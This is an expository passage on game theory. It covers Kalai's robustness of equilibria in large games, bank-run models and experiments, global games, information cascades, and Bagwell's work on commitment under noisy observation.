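Equilibria that pass the ex-post test are robust in every extensive version. This needs its own proof because a player who sees only some of the others' choices might want to change his own, even if he would have no regrets after seeing them all. Kalai gives the example of a parent who doesn't insure a child's car. An accident is unlikely, so the parent will probably not regret the decision once the child is home. But if the child is late, the parent has good reason to regret it, even though there has probably been no accident.

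Suppose a player reaches a point where he could gain more than ε + ζ on average by changing his plans, for some small ζ. The other players stick to their strategies whatever they see, so his change can't affect what they do. He gains at most ε in outcomes that pass the ex-post test and at most 1 in the others. His average gain can therefore exceed ε + ζ only if, given what he knows, the chance of an outcome that fails the test is greater than ζ. Such outcomes have a total probability of at most ρ, so the probability that he reaches such a point is at most ρ/ζ. The probability that at least one of the *n* players does is at most *n*ρ/ζ. The factor of *n* makes little difference, because ρ falls exponentially as *n* grows.

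With 1,000 computer buyers and both ε and ζ set to 0.1, ρ is about two in a trillion and *n*ρ/ζ is about two in 100 million. In any extensive version, the chance that anyone can gain more than 0.2 is at most *n*ρ/ζ.

### One expert whom everybody wants to match

The theorem's first condition limits how much any one player can matter. It rules out 1,000 people playing matching pennies in 500 pairs, because they are playing 500 two-person games, and the loser in each pair would like to switch to the other side of the coin. Players can still have different roles. "Buyer" and "seller" can be types, so a seller's payoff may depend on what buyers do. *Partially-Specified Large Games* (Kalai, 2005) even allows a type called Mr Jones that only one player can have. But the number of types has to stay limited as the number of players grows, so not every player can have a unique type.

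Later work relaxed this condition. Kalai and Deb (2015), in *Stability in large Bayesian games with heterogeneous players*, showed that a class of large games passes the ex-post test even though players' identities matter. Gradwohl and Kalai (2021), in their survey *Large Games*, identify low strategic sensitivity as the crucial property, meaning that no player's action can change another's payoff by much. A game in which people care only about their neighbours in a social network can have this property if everyone has many neighbours.

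Two many-player versions of matching pennies show why payoffs need to be smooth. In the first, each man's payoff is the share of women whose coins match his, and each woman's is the share of men whose coins don't match hers. If everyone tosses a coin, both groups split almost evenly and nobody can gain much by switching. *Private Information in Large Games* (Kalai, 2000) describes the second, in which an odd number of game theorists and an odd number of poets choose between two computers. A game theorist gets 1 if at least half of the poets choose the same computer as he does, and a poet gets 1 if fewer than half of the game theorists choose the same computer as he does. Otherwise they get 0. Even when both groups split almost evenly, a majority of one person is enough to determine the payoffs, so whatever they choose, more than half of one group gets 0 and would get 1 by switching.

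Kalai's main counterexample is a game in which one expert and many other players each choose between two computers, I and M. The expert is equally likely to prefer either computer and gets 1 for choosing the one he prefers. Each of the other players gets 1 for matching the expert's choice and 0 otherwise. In simultaneous play, it is an equilibrium for the expert to choose the computer he prefers and for everyone else to toss a coin. However many players there are, about half of them will regret their choice once they learn his. If he chooses first and the others can see his choice, they all copy him. Adding players therefore does not make order and visibility less important in this game.

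The expert makes up only 1/*n* of the players, which shrinks towards zero as the group grows. But changing his type from one who prefers I to one who prefers M can change everyone else's payoff from 0 to 1. No smooth function of the proportions can behave like this for every *n*.

The same thing can happen when nobody randomises. In another of Kalai's examples, every player except an expert gets 1/3 for choosing the computer they prefer and another 2/3 for choosing the one the expert prefers. They don't know the expert's preference, so they choose their own favourites and expect 2/3, compared with 1/3 from the other computer. When the expert's choice is revealed, almost half of them have only 1/3 and could get 2/3 by switching.

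Ronen Gradwohl and Omer Reingold found a weaker kind of stability that holds even in games like this. If types are independent and a player sees only the choices of a fairly small random sample of the others, he can probably gain little by changing his own choice. For example, someone who sees ten choices out of a million will almost certainly not see the expert's.

Payoffs need to be smooth only near the outcomes that are likely to occur. Suppose the computer buyers all got a bonus if more than 90 per cent of them chose the same computer. Payoffs would jump at 90 per cent, but 1,000 buyers choosing their favourites would almost never reach that share. The theorem does not help if the jump is close to the expected outcome, as it can be in games where a certain number of people must act before anyone benefits.

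### Going out during an epidemic

Gradwohl and Kalai illustrate the theory with a game about social isolation. Each person chooses between staying home, which gives a payoff of *h*, and going out, which gives 1 − *p*, where *p* is the share of other people who are out. Suppose *h* is 0.4. If everyone goes out with probability 0.6, each person expects a payoff of 0.4 from either choice, so this is an equilibrium.

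With two people, both are out or both are at home 52 per cent of the time, and at least one would then want to change after seeing what the other did. With 1,000 people, the share who are out is between 57 and 63 per cent about 95 per cent of the time, and nobody can then gain more than about 0.03 by changing. People may phone friends, follow the news, or step outside, see the traffic and go back in, but none of this gives them much reason to change their plans.

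A government could use this model to predict the effect of making it easier to stay at home. If *h* rises to 0.5, the share of people who go out falls to about 50 per cent. Gradwohl and Kalai stress that the reliability of such a prediction matters as much as the average. A policy that reliably gets half the population to go out is very different from one that is equally likely to get a quarter or three quarters out.

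The equilibrium can also withstand some people behaving unpredictably. If 50 of the 1,000 do whatever they like, the share who are out changes by at most about 5 percentage points, so nobody else can gain more than about 0.05 by reacting. Gradwohl and Reingold proved that when strategic sensitivity is low, the number of unpredictable players an equilibrium can withstand grows in proportion to the total number of players.

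Gradwohl and Kalai then change the game to show why types have to be independent. A television programme is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a one in three chance of being indifferent to it, and indifferent people get 0.5 at home and 1 − *p* if they go out. Everyone else knows whether the programme is good and goes out only if it is bad, so about two thirds of people go out together or stay in together. Indifferent people would like to go out when the others stay in, but they don't know when that will be. If they all go out, they get about 2/3 when the programme is good and almost nothing when it is bad.

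A larger population doesn't help, because a single fact drives the choices of two thirds of its members. Adding people averages out their independent differences but not the effect of a shared influence. The same problem arises when people act on the same news or infer something from each other's choices.

Milder dependence may do less harm. Gradwohl and Reingold showed that robustness still holds if any two players' types are independent, even if larger groups of types are not. Repetition can also help. If the programme is a series whose quality hardly changes and everyone learns each day how many people went out, they will learn to predict the next day's number. Kalai and Shmaya found that when there are many players, such predictions fail in only a limited number of periods. The limit depends on how accurate the players' initial beliefs were and how accurate the predictions must be.

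Even with independent types, the theorem assumes that players know the probabilities. Computer buyers expect an even split because they know that each person is equally likely to prefer either computer. Kalai calls this a strong assumption and leaves open how a large population would learn the probabilities. The assumption is easier to accept for commuters who make the same choice every day than for strangers who choose once.

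Modellers often simplify further by treating a large crowd as a continuum of infinitely small players. An equilibrium of that game may not be an exact equilibrium for any finite number of players, so Kalai's theorem doesn't directly apply. *The equilibrium properties of obvious strategy profiles in games with many players* (2024) studies whether such equilibria remain stable once players see what others have done.

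### Robust equilibria that rest on empty threats

Extensive robustness requires only that an equilibrium remain a Nash equilibrium. If there is no private information, every Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises is exactly robust, even with two players. Each player takes the same action whatever they see, which is a best reply to others who do the same. In the duopoly, quantities of 40 and 40 remain an equilibrium even if firm 2 can see firm 1's quantity, because firm 2's strategy is to make 40 regardless. In the cost-sharing game, the ten users who all chose the expensive machine would also stay with it. The theorem therefore adds something only when players randomise or have private information. It can't settle the dispute with those who use backward induction to rule out bad equilibria.

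Kalai accepts that this limit is unavoidable. In the battle of the sexes with visible moves, the only subgame-perfect outcome is the first mover's favourite, so no equilibrium can be subgame perfect for both orders of play. But he argues that the problem becomes less serious as the number of players grows. Suppose a million women and then a million men choose between computers I and M, one at a time, and each sees all earlier choices. Each player's payoff is the share of the population that makes the same choice, multiplied by 0.9 for men who choose M and women who choose I.

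Backward induction predicts that everyone will choose M, the women's favourite. Everyone choosing I is also a Nash equilibrium, in which each woman gets 0.9. With only one woman and one man, this second equilibrium rests on an empty threat, because the man would follow if the woman chose M. With two million players, the first woman to choose M gets almost nothing if nobody follows her, and she does better than 0.9 only if more than 90 per cent of the population ends up choosing M. The next woman faces the same problem. By Kalai's count, about a million players must depart from the equilibrium before choosing I becomes a mistake for anyone who expects all later players to choose I.

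This is a reasonable account of why a crowd might stay where it is, and it fits doubts that people can reason backwards through long games. But it is a separate argument from the theorem, and it applies equally to conventions that are bad for everyone. Kalai mentions keyboard layouts and systems of measurement as inefficient choices that persist despite efforts to replace them.

A richer version of a game can also have equilibria that the simultaneous game lacks. Suppose computer buyers can let an agent choose for them, and the agent buys them all the computer that most of them like. If everyone uses the agent, the average payoff is about 0.95 instead of 0.55, and no single buyer has a reason to stop using it. It is also an equilibrium for everyone to ignore the agent and choose their favourite, but only this second equilibrium exists in the simultaneous game.

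The word "approximately" may also allow larger gains from deviating than it seems to. In the many-player matching pennies game, suppose the women see all the men's coins before choosing. A woman who still tosses a coin gives up 0.5 if there is one man, about 0.04 on average if there are 100, and about 0.013 if there are 1,000. This average loss shrinks only with the square root of the number of men, although the chance that the loss exceeds some fixed amount falls exponentially. If all the women pursued the extra 0.013, they would all choose the same side, and the even split would disappear. The simultaneous prediction therefore holds only if people ignore gains of that size.

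## Many actors who depend on a threshold or on each other's information

Kalai's theorem assumes that each person's private information is independent of everyone else's and that payoffs change smoothly with what the crowd does. Often one of these conditions fails. Investors in the same project are all guessing about the same facts, so their information is not independent. Bank depositors get their money back only if not too many others withdraw, so their payoffs can change abruptly. In such cases, the result can depend on whether people see each other's choices, however many people take part.

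### Bank runs

A bank lends out most of its deposits for long periods but lets depositors withdraw at any time. If they all withdraw at once, it can't pay everybody, so a depositor who expects others to withdraw has a reason to withdraw first. In 1983 Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig modelled this with impatient depositors, who need their money now, and patient ones, who earn more by waiting as long as the other patient depositors wait too. Nobody sees what the others choose. The model has one equilibrium in which every patient depositor waits and another in which they all withdraw and a sound bank fails.

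In *Do Social Networks Prevent or Promote Bank Runs?*, Kiss, Rodriguez-Lara and Rosa-García (2013) simplify the problem to a bank with one impatient depositor, who always withdraws, and two patient ones. Each of the three has deposited 40. The first two to withdraw get 50 each, and a third would get the remaining 20. A patient depositor's payoffs are therefore as follows.

| | The other patient depositor waits | The other patient depositor withdraws |
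|---|---|---|
| **She waits** | 70 | 30 |
| **She withdraws** | 50 | 50, or 20 if she is last in line |

If choices are hidden and a patient depositor doesn't know her place in the line, there is one equilibrium in which both patient depositors wait and another in which both withdraw. If the other patient depositor waits, she gets 70 by waiting and 50 by withdrawing. If the other withdraws, she gets 30 by waiting and an average of 40 by withdrawing, since withdrawing gives her 50 in two of the three places in line and 20 in the remaining one.

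If depositors choose in turn and see earlier choices, only the good equilibrium survives:

1. A patient depositor who is third always waits. She gets 70 instead of 50 if one person has withdrawn, and 30 instead of 20 if two have.
2. A patient depositor who is second and sees that the first waited will also wait, for 70 instead of 50.
3. A patient depositor who is first therefore knows that the other patient depositor will follow her if she waits, so she waits.
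4. If the second depositor sees a withdrawal, she can infer that it came from the impatient depositor, because a patient one would have waited. The third depositor must then be patient and will wait, so the second waits too.

The argument only needs the second depositor to see the first one's choice. It doesn't matter what the third can see.

### Laboratory banks

Kiss and colleagues tested this prediction with 48 students at the University of Alicante, who played 15 rounds in pairs while a computer played the impatient depositor. The students knew their place in the line, and the experimenters varied who could see whose choice. At least one student withdrew in 27 per cent of the banks where the second depositor could see the first one's choice, compared with 51 per cent where she couldn't.

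Seeing earlier choices reduced runs only when the first depositor was a student. In those banks, runs happened no more than 13 per cent of the time when all earlier choices were visible. When the first depositor was the computer, which always withdrew, runs were about as common as when nobody could see earlier choices. Many students who saw a withdrawal didn't draw the inference in step 4. About one in five withdrew even when they were third in line, where waiting always pays more.

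Kiss, Rodriguez-Lara and Rosa-Garcia (2018), in *Who runs first to the bank?*, used the same payoffs with 312 participants, half in a hidden version and half in a visible one. Each played one paid round and said in advance what she would do in every situation she might face as a patient depositor.

| Situation of a patient depositor | Share who withdrew |
|---|---|
| Choices hidden | 15.4% |
| Choices visible, first in line | 21.8% |
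| Second, after seeing the first wait | 5.1% |
| Second, after seeing the first withdraw | 57.7% |
| Third, after seeing one withdrawal | 8.6% |
| Third, after seeing two withdrawals | 9.0% |

At these rates, two patient depositors drawn at random would produce a run in 28 per cent of banks when choices are hidden. When choices are visible, the figure is 61 per cent if the impatient depositor comes first and about 27 per cent if she doesn't. Since she is equally likely to be anywhere in the line, the average is 39 per cent. Visibility therefore made runs more common, although in theory it should have eliminated them.

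The results of the two experiments differ most when choices are hidden. Runs happened in 51 per cent of banks in the first experiment and would happen in 28 per cent in the second. A likely reason is that students in the first experiment knew their position, so anyone in the first two places could withdraw and be sure of getting 50. In the second, a depositor who withdrew risked being last and getting 20. The first experiment also had only 48 students, who played repeatedly, and those who had seen more runs in earlier rounds were more likely to withdraw.

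In both experiments, people who saw a withdrawal tended to withdraw too. The same three economists call this a panic, and in *Panic bank runs* (2018) they report that it happens even when the bank is sound and depositors have no coordination problem. In the 2018 experiment, which had 312 participants, second depositors who saw a withdrawal were about equally likely to withdraw whether they thought the impatient depositor or the patient one had made it. This suggests that seeing a withdrawal matters more than working out who made it.

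Some people also wanted others to see them wait. Before choosing, participants could bid up to 20 for an early place in the line. In the visible version, those who planned to wait if they came first bid 7.5 on average, and those who planned to withdraw bid 5.7. *On the effects of deposit insurance and observability on bank runs* (Kiss, Rodriguez-Lara and Rosa-García, 2012) found that more generous deposit insurance reduced runs when choices were hidden, but not necessarily when they were visible.

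### An investment game with private estimates

Diamond and Dybvig's model doesn't predict which equilibrium a large group of depositors will reach. In 1993 Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed how to select one by assuming that each player has a slightly inaccurate private estimate of the facts. They called the resulting models global games. Morris and Shin's *Global Games* (2000) extended Carlsson and van Damme's main example to a large number of players.

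Each person can invest in a project or stay out. Staying out pays 0. Investing pays

θ + (share of the others who invest) − 1,

where θ is the strength of the project. The game also fits a bank if "investing" means leaving money in the account. If θ is 0.3, investing pays only if more than 70 per cent of the others invest.

When everyone knows θ exactly, each agent is better off investing if θ is above 1 and staying out if it is below 0, whatever the others do. If θ is between 0 and 1, "everyone invests" and "nobody invests" are both equilibria.

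Now suppose that each person sees only an estimate of θ, with an independent random error whose standard deviation is 0.05, and has no other information about θ. Someone with an estimate below 0 stays out, because she expects to lose even if everyone else invests. Someone with an estimate of 0.05 needs more than 95 per cent of the others to invest, but she thinks that about a quarter of them have estimates below 0 and will stay out, so she stays out too. This reasoning rules out investing for anyone with an estimate below about 0.09. Once everyone understands that, the same reasoning rules out investing below 0.16, then below 0.22, and so on up to 1/2. Starting from the top, people with estimates above 1 invest, then those above 0.91, then 0.84, and so on down to 1/2.

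The process stops at 1/2 because a person with that estimate is indifferent between investing and not investing. She thinks the others are equally likely to have higher or lower estimates than hers, so she expects half of them to invest and her own payoff from investing to be 1/2 + 1/2 − 1 = 0. A cutoff of 0.3 couldn't last, because a person with an estimate of 0.3 would expect to lose 0.2 by investing.

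| True θ | Share who invest |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 2% |
| 0.45 | 16% |
| 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.55 | 84% |
| 0.60 | 98% |

Smaller errors make the change from 2 to 98 per cent more abrupt, but the cutoff stays at 1/2. Penta and Zuazo-Garin found the same kind of infection with doubts about visibility, whereas here the doubt is about payoffs. Morris and Shin point out that nobody has to reason through all the steps. A person who treats every possible share of investors as equally likely, and then takes the better option, will behave the same way.

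Kalai's theorem doesn't apply, because everyone's estimate reflects the same θ. If θ is 0.52, about 66 per cent of people invest and gain 0.18 each. The other 34 per cent would want to switch once they saw this, and adding more people doesn't reduce their share or their regret.

### The same investment in sequence

Suppose instead that 1,000 people know θ, choose one at a time and see every earlier choice. Let θ be 0.3. The last person gains by investing if no more than 299 of the other 999 have stayed out. Anyone earlier in the line who sees that no more than 299 people have stayed out can therefore count on everyone after him to invest if he does, so he invests. The first person sees that nobody has stayed out, so he invests, and so does everyone after him. Each person gets 0.3. For any other θ above 0, everyone also invests, and each person gets θ.

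| Strength of the project | Simultaneous choice with private estimates | Fully sequential choice |
|---|---|---|
| θ below 0 | Almost nobody invests | Nobody invests |
| θ between 0 and 1/2 | Almost nobody invests | Everybody invests |
| θ above 1/2 | Almost everybody invests | Everybody invests |

When θ is between 0 and 1/2, the two models predict different outcomes. Morris and Shin note that investment by everyone would be best for the group throughout this range, but the simultaneous version predicts that it won't happen. For a bank with a θ of 0.3, a regulator using the simultaneous model would expect a run, while one using the other model would not.

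The sequential prediction is hard to believe for a bank with thousands of depositors. The first person to leave her money in would lose 0.7 if nobody followed her, so she has to trust that later depositors can see what she did and will reason correctly. But they can't see it, because a queue outside a branch contains only people who are withdrawing. Depositors are more like the laboratory subjects who chose second after seeing a withdrawal, more than half of whom withdrew. They also don't know how many people need cash that day, so unlike the second depositor in a bank of three, they can't work out whether a withdrawal is a sign of panic.

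Real bank runs range from almost hidden to partly visible to other depositors. Kiss and colleagues contrast Washington Mutual in 2008, where customers withdrew online and couldn't see each other, with Northern Rock in 2007, which had long lines in the street and heavy press coverage. In *Understanding Bank Runs*, Rajkamal Iyer and Manju Puri applied methods from epidemiology to minute-by-minute withdrawal records to estimate how a run spread from one depositor to another, and found that social networks mattered. *Bank runs via social networks* (2025) simulates households that decide whether to withdraw by looking at what others in their social network have done. In such a run, each depositor sees a few other people's choices in no fixed order.

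The simultaneous model with private estimates is the better of the two for an online run. It is also the safer choice for a regulator when people can see the queues, because it doesn't rely on people seeing that others are calm, which they can't. But it leaves out the effect of the queue, which made things worse in the laboratory. It also assumes that people's information is mostly private. Morris and Shin explain that people learn from a public announcement about both θ and what everyone else now believes. A bland statement from a central bank can therefore cause a large and entirely rational reaction.

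### Choosing when to act

In both versions of the investment game, the rules fix when each person chooses, but real investors can often decide whether to invest early or wait. Dasgupta's *Coordination, Learning, and Delay* (2001) compares fixed and chosen timing in a model with so many people that no single person's choice affects the outcome. A project succeeds if the share of people who invest is at least 1 − θ. Investing costs *c*. Success pays 1 to early investors and 1 − *k* to late ones, so *k* is the cost of waiting. Everyone has a private estimate of θ, and people who choose late also see, almost exactly, how many invested early.

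When the estimates are very accurate, each arrangement has its own threshold for θ, above which the project succeeds. A lower threshold means that more projects succeed.

| Arrangement | Threshold | With *c* = 0.3 and *k* = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses early | *c* | 0.30 |
| Everyone chooses late | *c*/(1 − *k*) | 0.46 |
| Half must choose early and half late | the average of the two | 0.38 |
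| People choose when to act | *c*²/((*c* + *k*)(1 − *k*)) | 0.21 |

The third row matters to the dispute about sequential models because the late group can see what the early group did, yet the project is no likelier to succeed. If waiting costs nothing, the threshold is 0.30 whether everyone chooses at once or half the crowd chooses after seeing what the other half did. Backward induction worked with 1,000 people because each could see that his own choice would keep the chain going, whereas in Dasgupta's crowd one person's choice changes nothing that anyone else sees. Seeing the early choices still helps late investors individually, because they make fewer mistakes about whether the project will succeed.

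Letting people choose when to invest lowers the threshold. Those with the most encouraging estimates invest early to avoid losing *k* by waiting, and the others see this and join them. If *k* is close to zero, nearly everyone waits, so there is nothing to see and the threshold goes back to 0.30. If *k* is so large that late investment is hardly worthwhile, nobody joins late, and the threshold is again 0.30. The option to wait lowers the threshold most when *k* is halfway between these extremes, which is *k* = 0.35 in this example.

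Dasgupta's result goes against an earlier argument by the economist Jay Pil Choi, who thought that people choosing between new technologies might do better without the option of waiting, because progress is slow when everyone hopes somebody else will go first. Dasgupta finds the same reluctance in his model, but the information from early investors more than makes up for it.

In *Dynamic coordination games* (Gale 1995), every equilibrium comes close to the efficient outcome when a fixed number of players know the payoffs and can react quickly to each other. Dasgupta reports that a version with infinitely many players has a range of equilibria instead. As in the investment game, the near-efficient result depends on having few enough players that each one's move matters.

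Qi (2022), in *Learning and Strategic Delay in a Dynamic Coordination Game*, separates the effect of being able to wait from the effect of learning. Investors can act once, in any of several periods, and waiting makes the investment less valuable. If they learn nothing while they wait, the outcome is the same as when everyone chooses once and simultaneously. If they learn even roughly how many others have already invested, coordination succeeds more often. Compared with a one-off game, investors are more cautious in the middle periods, because they can still learn more, and bolder in the last one. This supports the standard view that timing matters only through what people observe, in a setting where they choose when to move.

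Some laboratory evidence suggests that choosing when to act helps. Brindisi and Hyndman (2011), in *The Effect of Endogenous Timing on Coordination Under Asymmetric Information*, gave players private information about whether an investment was worthwhile and let them choose when to decide. An early investment can help the other player by revealing what the first player knows and by removing the risk of investing alone. Participants did significantly better than when they had to choose simultaneously, and the revealed information influenced their behaviour more than the removal of risk.

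Jin, Zhou and Brandenburger (2020), in *Coordination via Delay*, studied a game without private information. Two players each choose between a safe option and a risky one that pays more if both choose it. When they can wait before choosing, a player who doesn't immediately take the safe option signals that she means to take the risky one later. In their experiment, being able to wait made the better outcome significantly more common. Both studies involve pairs, where a player's delay or early move is easy to notice, so they provide little evidence about crowds.

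### When a queue copies its first members

In all the games so far, people care about others' choices because those choices change their own payoffs. But even when people's payoffs don't depend on what others do, earlier choices can influence them by revealing what others know. Abhijit Banerjee published a model of this kind of herding in 1992, as did Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, who called the result an information cascade.

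Suppose that one of two restaurants, A and B, is better, with equal odds for each. Everyone wants only to eat at the better restaurant and gets an independent private tip that is right 70 per cent of the time. People choose in turn and see where the earlier ones went, but not what tips they had.

The first person follows her tip. If the second has the same tip, he goes to the same restaurant. If he has the opposite tip, the two cancel out, and we suppose he follows his own. The third person can therefore work out both earlier tips. If both people went to A, she goes to A even if her own tip says B, because it is two tips against one. Her choice then reveals nothing about her tip, so the fourth person is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him. If the first two went to different restaurants, their tips cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first.

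A herd therefore forms as soon as one restaurant is two people ahead. The first two people both have the right tip with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both have the wrong one with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If their tips differ, the process starts again, so the queue eventually settles on the better restaurant with probability 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 84.5 per cent. If people with balanced evidence toss a coin instead of following their own tip, that probability falls to 75.3 per cent.

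If everyone chooses simultaneously, they all follow their own tips, and the majority is a much better guide.

| Number of people | Majority is right, independent choices | Last person is right, visible queue |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 81.9% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 84.3% |
| 21 | 97.4% | 84.5% |
| 101 | 99.999% | 84.5% |

Choices stop improving along the queue because they stop revealing new information. On average, a herd forms after three or four people, and the tips of everyone behind them are lost. A thousand people who all go to restaurant A provide no more evidence than the first two whose choices started the herd. If the same thousand people choose independently and split 700 to 300, an observer can be practically certain that the majority is right.

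Seeing what others choose can still help an individual. Someone late in a visible queue is right 84.5 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for someone who follows only her own tip. The two models differ mostly in how the results are distributed. When 1,000 people choose independently, about 700 get the better meal almost every time. When they can see the queue, nearly all of them get it in about five cases out of six, and hardly anyone does in the sixth. Adding people doesn't reduce this risk, because their choices aren't independent.

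A herd is also fragile, which is a second reason why public news can have such a large effect on crowds. Suppose a critic who is right 70 per cent of the time publicly recommends B after a herd has formed at A. A is now only one tip ahead, so if the next person's own tip favours B, they will go there, and the herd may break up.

Mixing simultaneous and sequential choice works better than either alone. If the first 21 people choose without seeing each other and everyone else then sees the totals, the rest of the queue settles on the better restaurant about 98 per cent of the time. Herding therefore depends on people seeing a few yes-or-no choices one after another. In Qi's model, investors learn from a noisy measure of how many others have invested, and if the game goes on for long enough, they learn exactly how good the investment is. Qi attributes this to a 1993 result by In Ho Lee. When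 behaviour responds to every small change in people's information, those who choose later can learn some of that information from it, so herding doesn't hide it.

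## How accurately earlier moves must be seen

The standard approach is to use a sequential model when later players see earlier moves and a simultaneous one when they don't. Many real situations fall in between. A firm may learn its rival's output from a trade report that is sometimes wrong, or it may have to pay an analyst to find out. In 1995 the economist Kyle Bagwell showed that, on a common reading of the theory, a slightly inaccurate view of a move has the same effect as no view at all, although one might expect it to have nearly the same effect as an accurate view.

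### Bagwell's example

Models of commitment usually assume that one player moves first and that the next player sees the move perfectly. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) separated these assumptions, using the example of a duopoly in which each firm can choose between only two quantities. The payoffs below, with the leader's first, come from *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016). Each firm ranks the four outcomes as it would in the earlier duopoly if the leader could make only 60 or 40 and the follower only 30 or 40.

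| | Follower: small | Follower: moderate |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader: large** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader: moderate** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the follower can't see the leader's output, the leader does better with moderate output whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and also chooses moderate output, so both get 4. If the follower can see the leader's output, she chooses small output when the leader's is large and moderate output when it is moderate. The leader then chooses large output and gets 5.

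Now suppose that the follower sees only a signal of the leader's output, and that the signal is wrong with a small probability *w*. An equilibrium in which the leader always chooses the large output is then impossible:

1. In equilibrium, players have correct expectations about each other's strategies. If the leader always chooses large, the follower is certain of this before she sees the signal.
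2. A signal of "moderate" doesn't change her mind, because a large output also produces that signal now and then. She concludes that the signal is wrong.
3. She therefore makes the small output whatever the signal.
4. The leader can now get 6 from the moderate output instead of 5 from the large one, so he switches.

If the leader always chooses the moderate output, the follower again ignores the signal and chooses the moderate output too. The leader gets 4 by staying with moderate and 3 by switching to large, so he stays. This is the only equilibrium in which nobody randomises, and it is the outcome of simultaneous play. The result is the same whether the signal is wrong one time in ten or one time in a million. The argument fails only when *w* is exactly zero, because a signal of "moderate" then proves that the leader chose moderate.

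Bagwell's general result covers games in which the follower has a single best reply to each of the leader's actions and any action can produce any signal. The second condition matters because, if the follower's estimate of the leader's output were never wrong by more than five units, she would notice any departure of more than ten from the output she expected, and the threat of her reaction could deter him.

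### An equilibrium close to the visible outcome

In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, van Damme and Hurkens (1997) objected that this conclusion depends on ignoring mixed strategies. They proved that the kind of game Bagwell studied always has a mixed equilibrium close to the visible-leader outcome when the noise is small. Bagwell had found such an equilibrium in his own example but gave it less weight.

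Suppose the leader chooses the large output with probability *p*. The follower always chooses the small output after a "large" signal, and chooses it with probability *r* after a "moderate" signal.

She will randomise after a signal of "moderate" only if she is indifferent between her two outputs. In this game she gains 1 by giving the right answer to the leader's output, whichever it is, so she is indifferent when the two explanations of the signal are equally likely. The leader chose large and the signal is wrong with probability *p* × *w*. He chose moderate and the signal is right with probability (1 − *p*) × (1 − *w*). These are equal when

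*p* = 1 − *w*.

The leader must be indifferent too. For any given reply he loses 1 by choosing large instead of moderate, and he gains 2 when the follower answers with small instead of moderate. Choosing large must therefore raise the probability of a small reply by exactly one half. That probability is (1 − *w*) + *w* × *r* if he chooses large and *w* + (1 − *w*) × *r* if he chooses moderate. The difference is (1 − 2*w*)(1 − *r*), which equals one half when

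*r* = (1 − 4*w*)/(2 − 4*w*).

The leader's expected payoff works out at 5 − *w*/(1 − 2*w*).

| Signal is wrong | Leader chooses large | Follower answers "moderate" with small | Leader's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time | 99% | 49% | 4.99 |
| 10% | 90% | 37.5% | 4.88 |
| 20% | 80% | 17% | 4.67 |

At an error rate of 25 per cent, *r* reaches zero. Turocy's numerical search confirms that the equilibrium exists only if the signal is right at least 75 per cent of the time. Up to that error rate, there is also a third equilibrium, in which the leader chooses large only with probability *w* and gets 4 + *w*/(1 − 2*w*).

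Van Damme and Hurkens argued that economists had never justified leaving out mixed strategies. They also built a theory for choosing among equilibria, based on work by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, that picks the equilibrium in the table. But Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, report that Jörg Oechssler and Karl Schlag came to the opposite conclusion in 2000, because almost all the learning and evolutionary processes they studied led to the simultaneous outcome.

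The mixed equilibrium does have features that make it hard to learn. The leader earns the same from both outputs, so it has no incentive to choose them with the equilibrium probabilities, whereas in the simultaneous outcome each firm would lose by changing its output. And however accurate the signal becomes, the follower must treat nearly half of all "moderate" signals as mistakes.

The result is similar with more players. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, allowed several leaders and followers. Noise can destroy some equilibria of the visible game. But they found that when the noise is small, at least one of the visible game's subgame-perfect outcomes remains approximately an equilibrium outcome, except in games whose payoffs happen to coincide in special ways.

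### How sure the follower is of the leader

Step 1 of Bagwell's argument assumes that the follower has no doubt about what the leader did. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer think this assumption makes the result unrealistic. A follower may be unsure whether the leader is rational, what he wants or what he expects of her. If so, information about his move has some value to her, and a leader who knows she will use it has a reason to influence her.

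In Bagwell's example, the follower needs only a very small doubt about her prediction of the leader's choice to believe the signal. She should believe a signal of "moderate" if (1 − *p*) × (1 − *w*) is greater than *p* × *w*. This simplifies to 1 − *p* > *w*, which means she thinks the leader is more likely to have chosen moderate than the signal is to be wrong. If 1 per cent of signals are wrong, a 2 per cent chance that he chose moderate is enough. If she believes every signal, the leader expects 5 − 2*w* from the large output and 4 + 2*w* from the moderate one, so he prefers large whenever *w* is below 25 per cent. Bagwell's conclusion therefore requires the follower to be more certain of her prediction than of the signal.

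In 1999, Giovanni Maggi modelled a leader who knows something that affects only his own payoff, such as his production costs. The follower knows his plan, perhaps to make a lot if costs are low and little if they are high, but she doesn't know his costs, so she learns something from the signal even in an equilibrium without randomising. According to Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, Maggi found that with little noise every equilibrium outcome is close to the one where the follower sees the leader's move perfectly, except possibly over a range of costs for which the leader's output is always the same. Kim, in *Proposing New Equilibrium Concepts in Dynamic Games with Noisy Signals*, adds that if the leader's private information also affects the follower's payoff, his output becomes a way of conveying it, and the first-mover advantage may or may not return.

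Kim proposes relaxing the rule for forming beliefs. His follower applies probability theory only if her signal was reasonably likely under the equilibrium action. Otherwise she may believe anything, including that the leader did something else. In his example, a worker's output equals his effort 9,999 times in 10,000 and falls one unit short otherwise. Under the usual rule, an employer who sees output one unit below the equilibrium effort must remain certain that the worker made that effort. Kim thinks it more reasonable to suspect that he didn't, and cites experiments in which people depart from probability theory more often after rare events.

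In Bagwell's example, this relaxed rule allows the leader to choose large while the follower believes the signal. It also allows the simultaneous outcome, so the leader's advantage is possible but not predicted. In games with more actions, the rule can allow any leader action between the one chosen in simultaneous play and the one chosen when the leader's move is visible. For a modeller who wants a prediction, it is more useful to ask how sure the follower is about the leader.

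### When looking costs something

In 2004, Felix Várdy studied the case where a follower can see the leader's move exactly, but only by paying. If the leader doesn't randomise, a follower in equilibrium already knows his move, so she doesn't pay to see it. The leader knows that she won't react to what he actually does, so they end up at the simultaneous outcome, however low the price.

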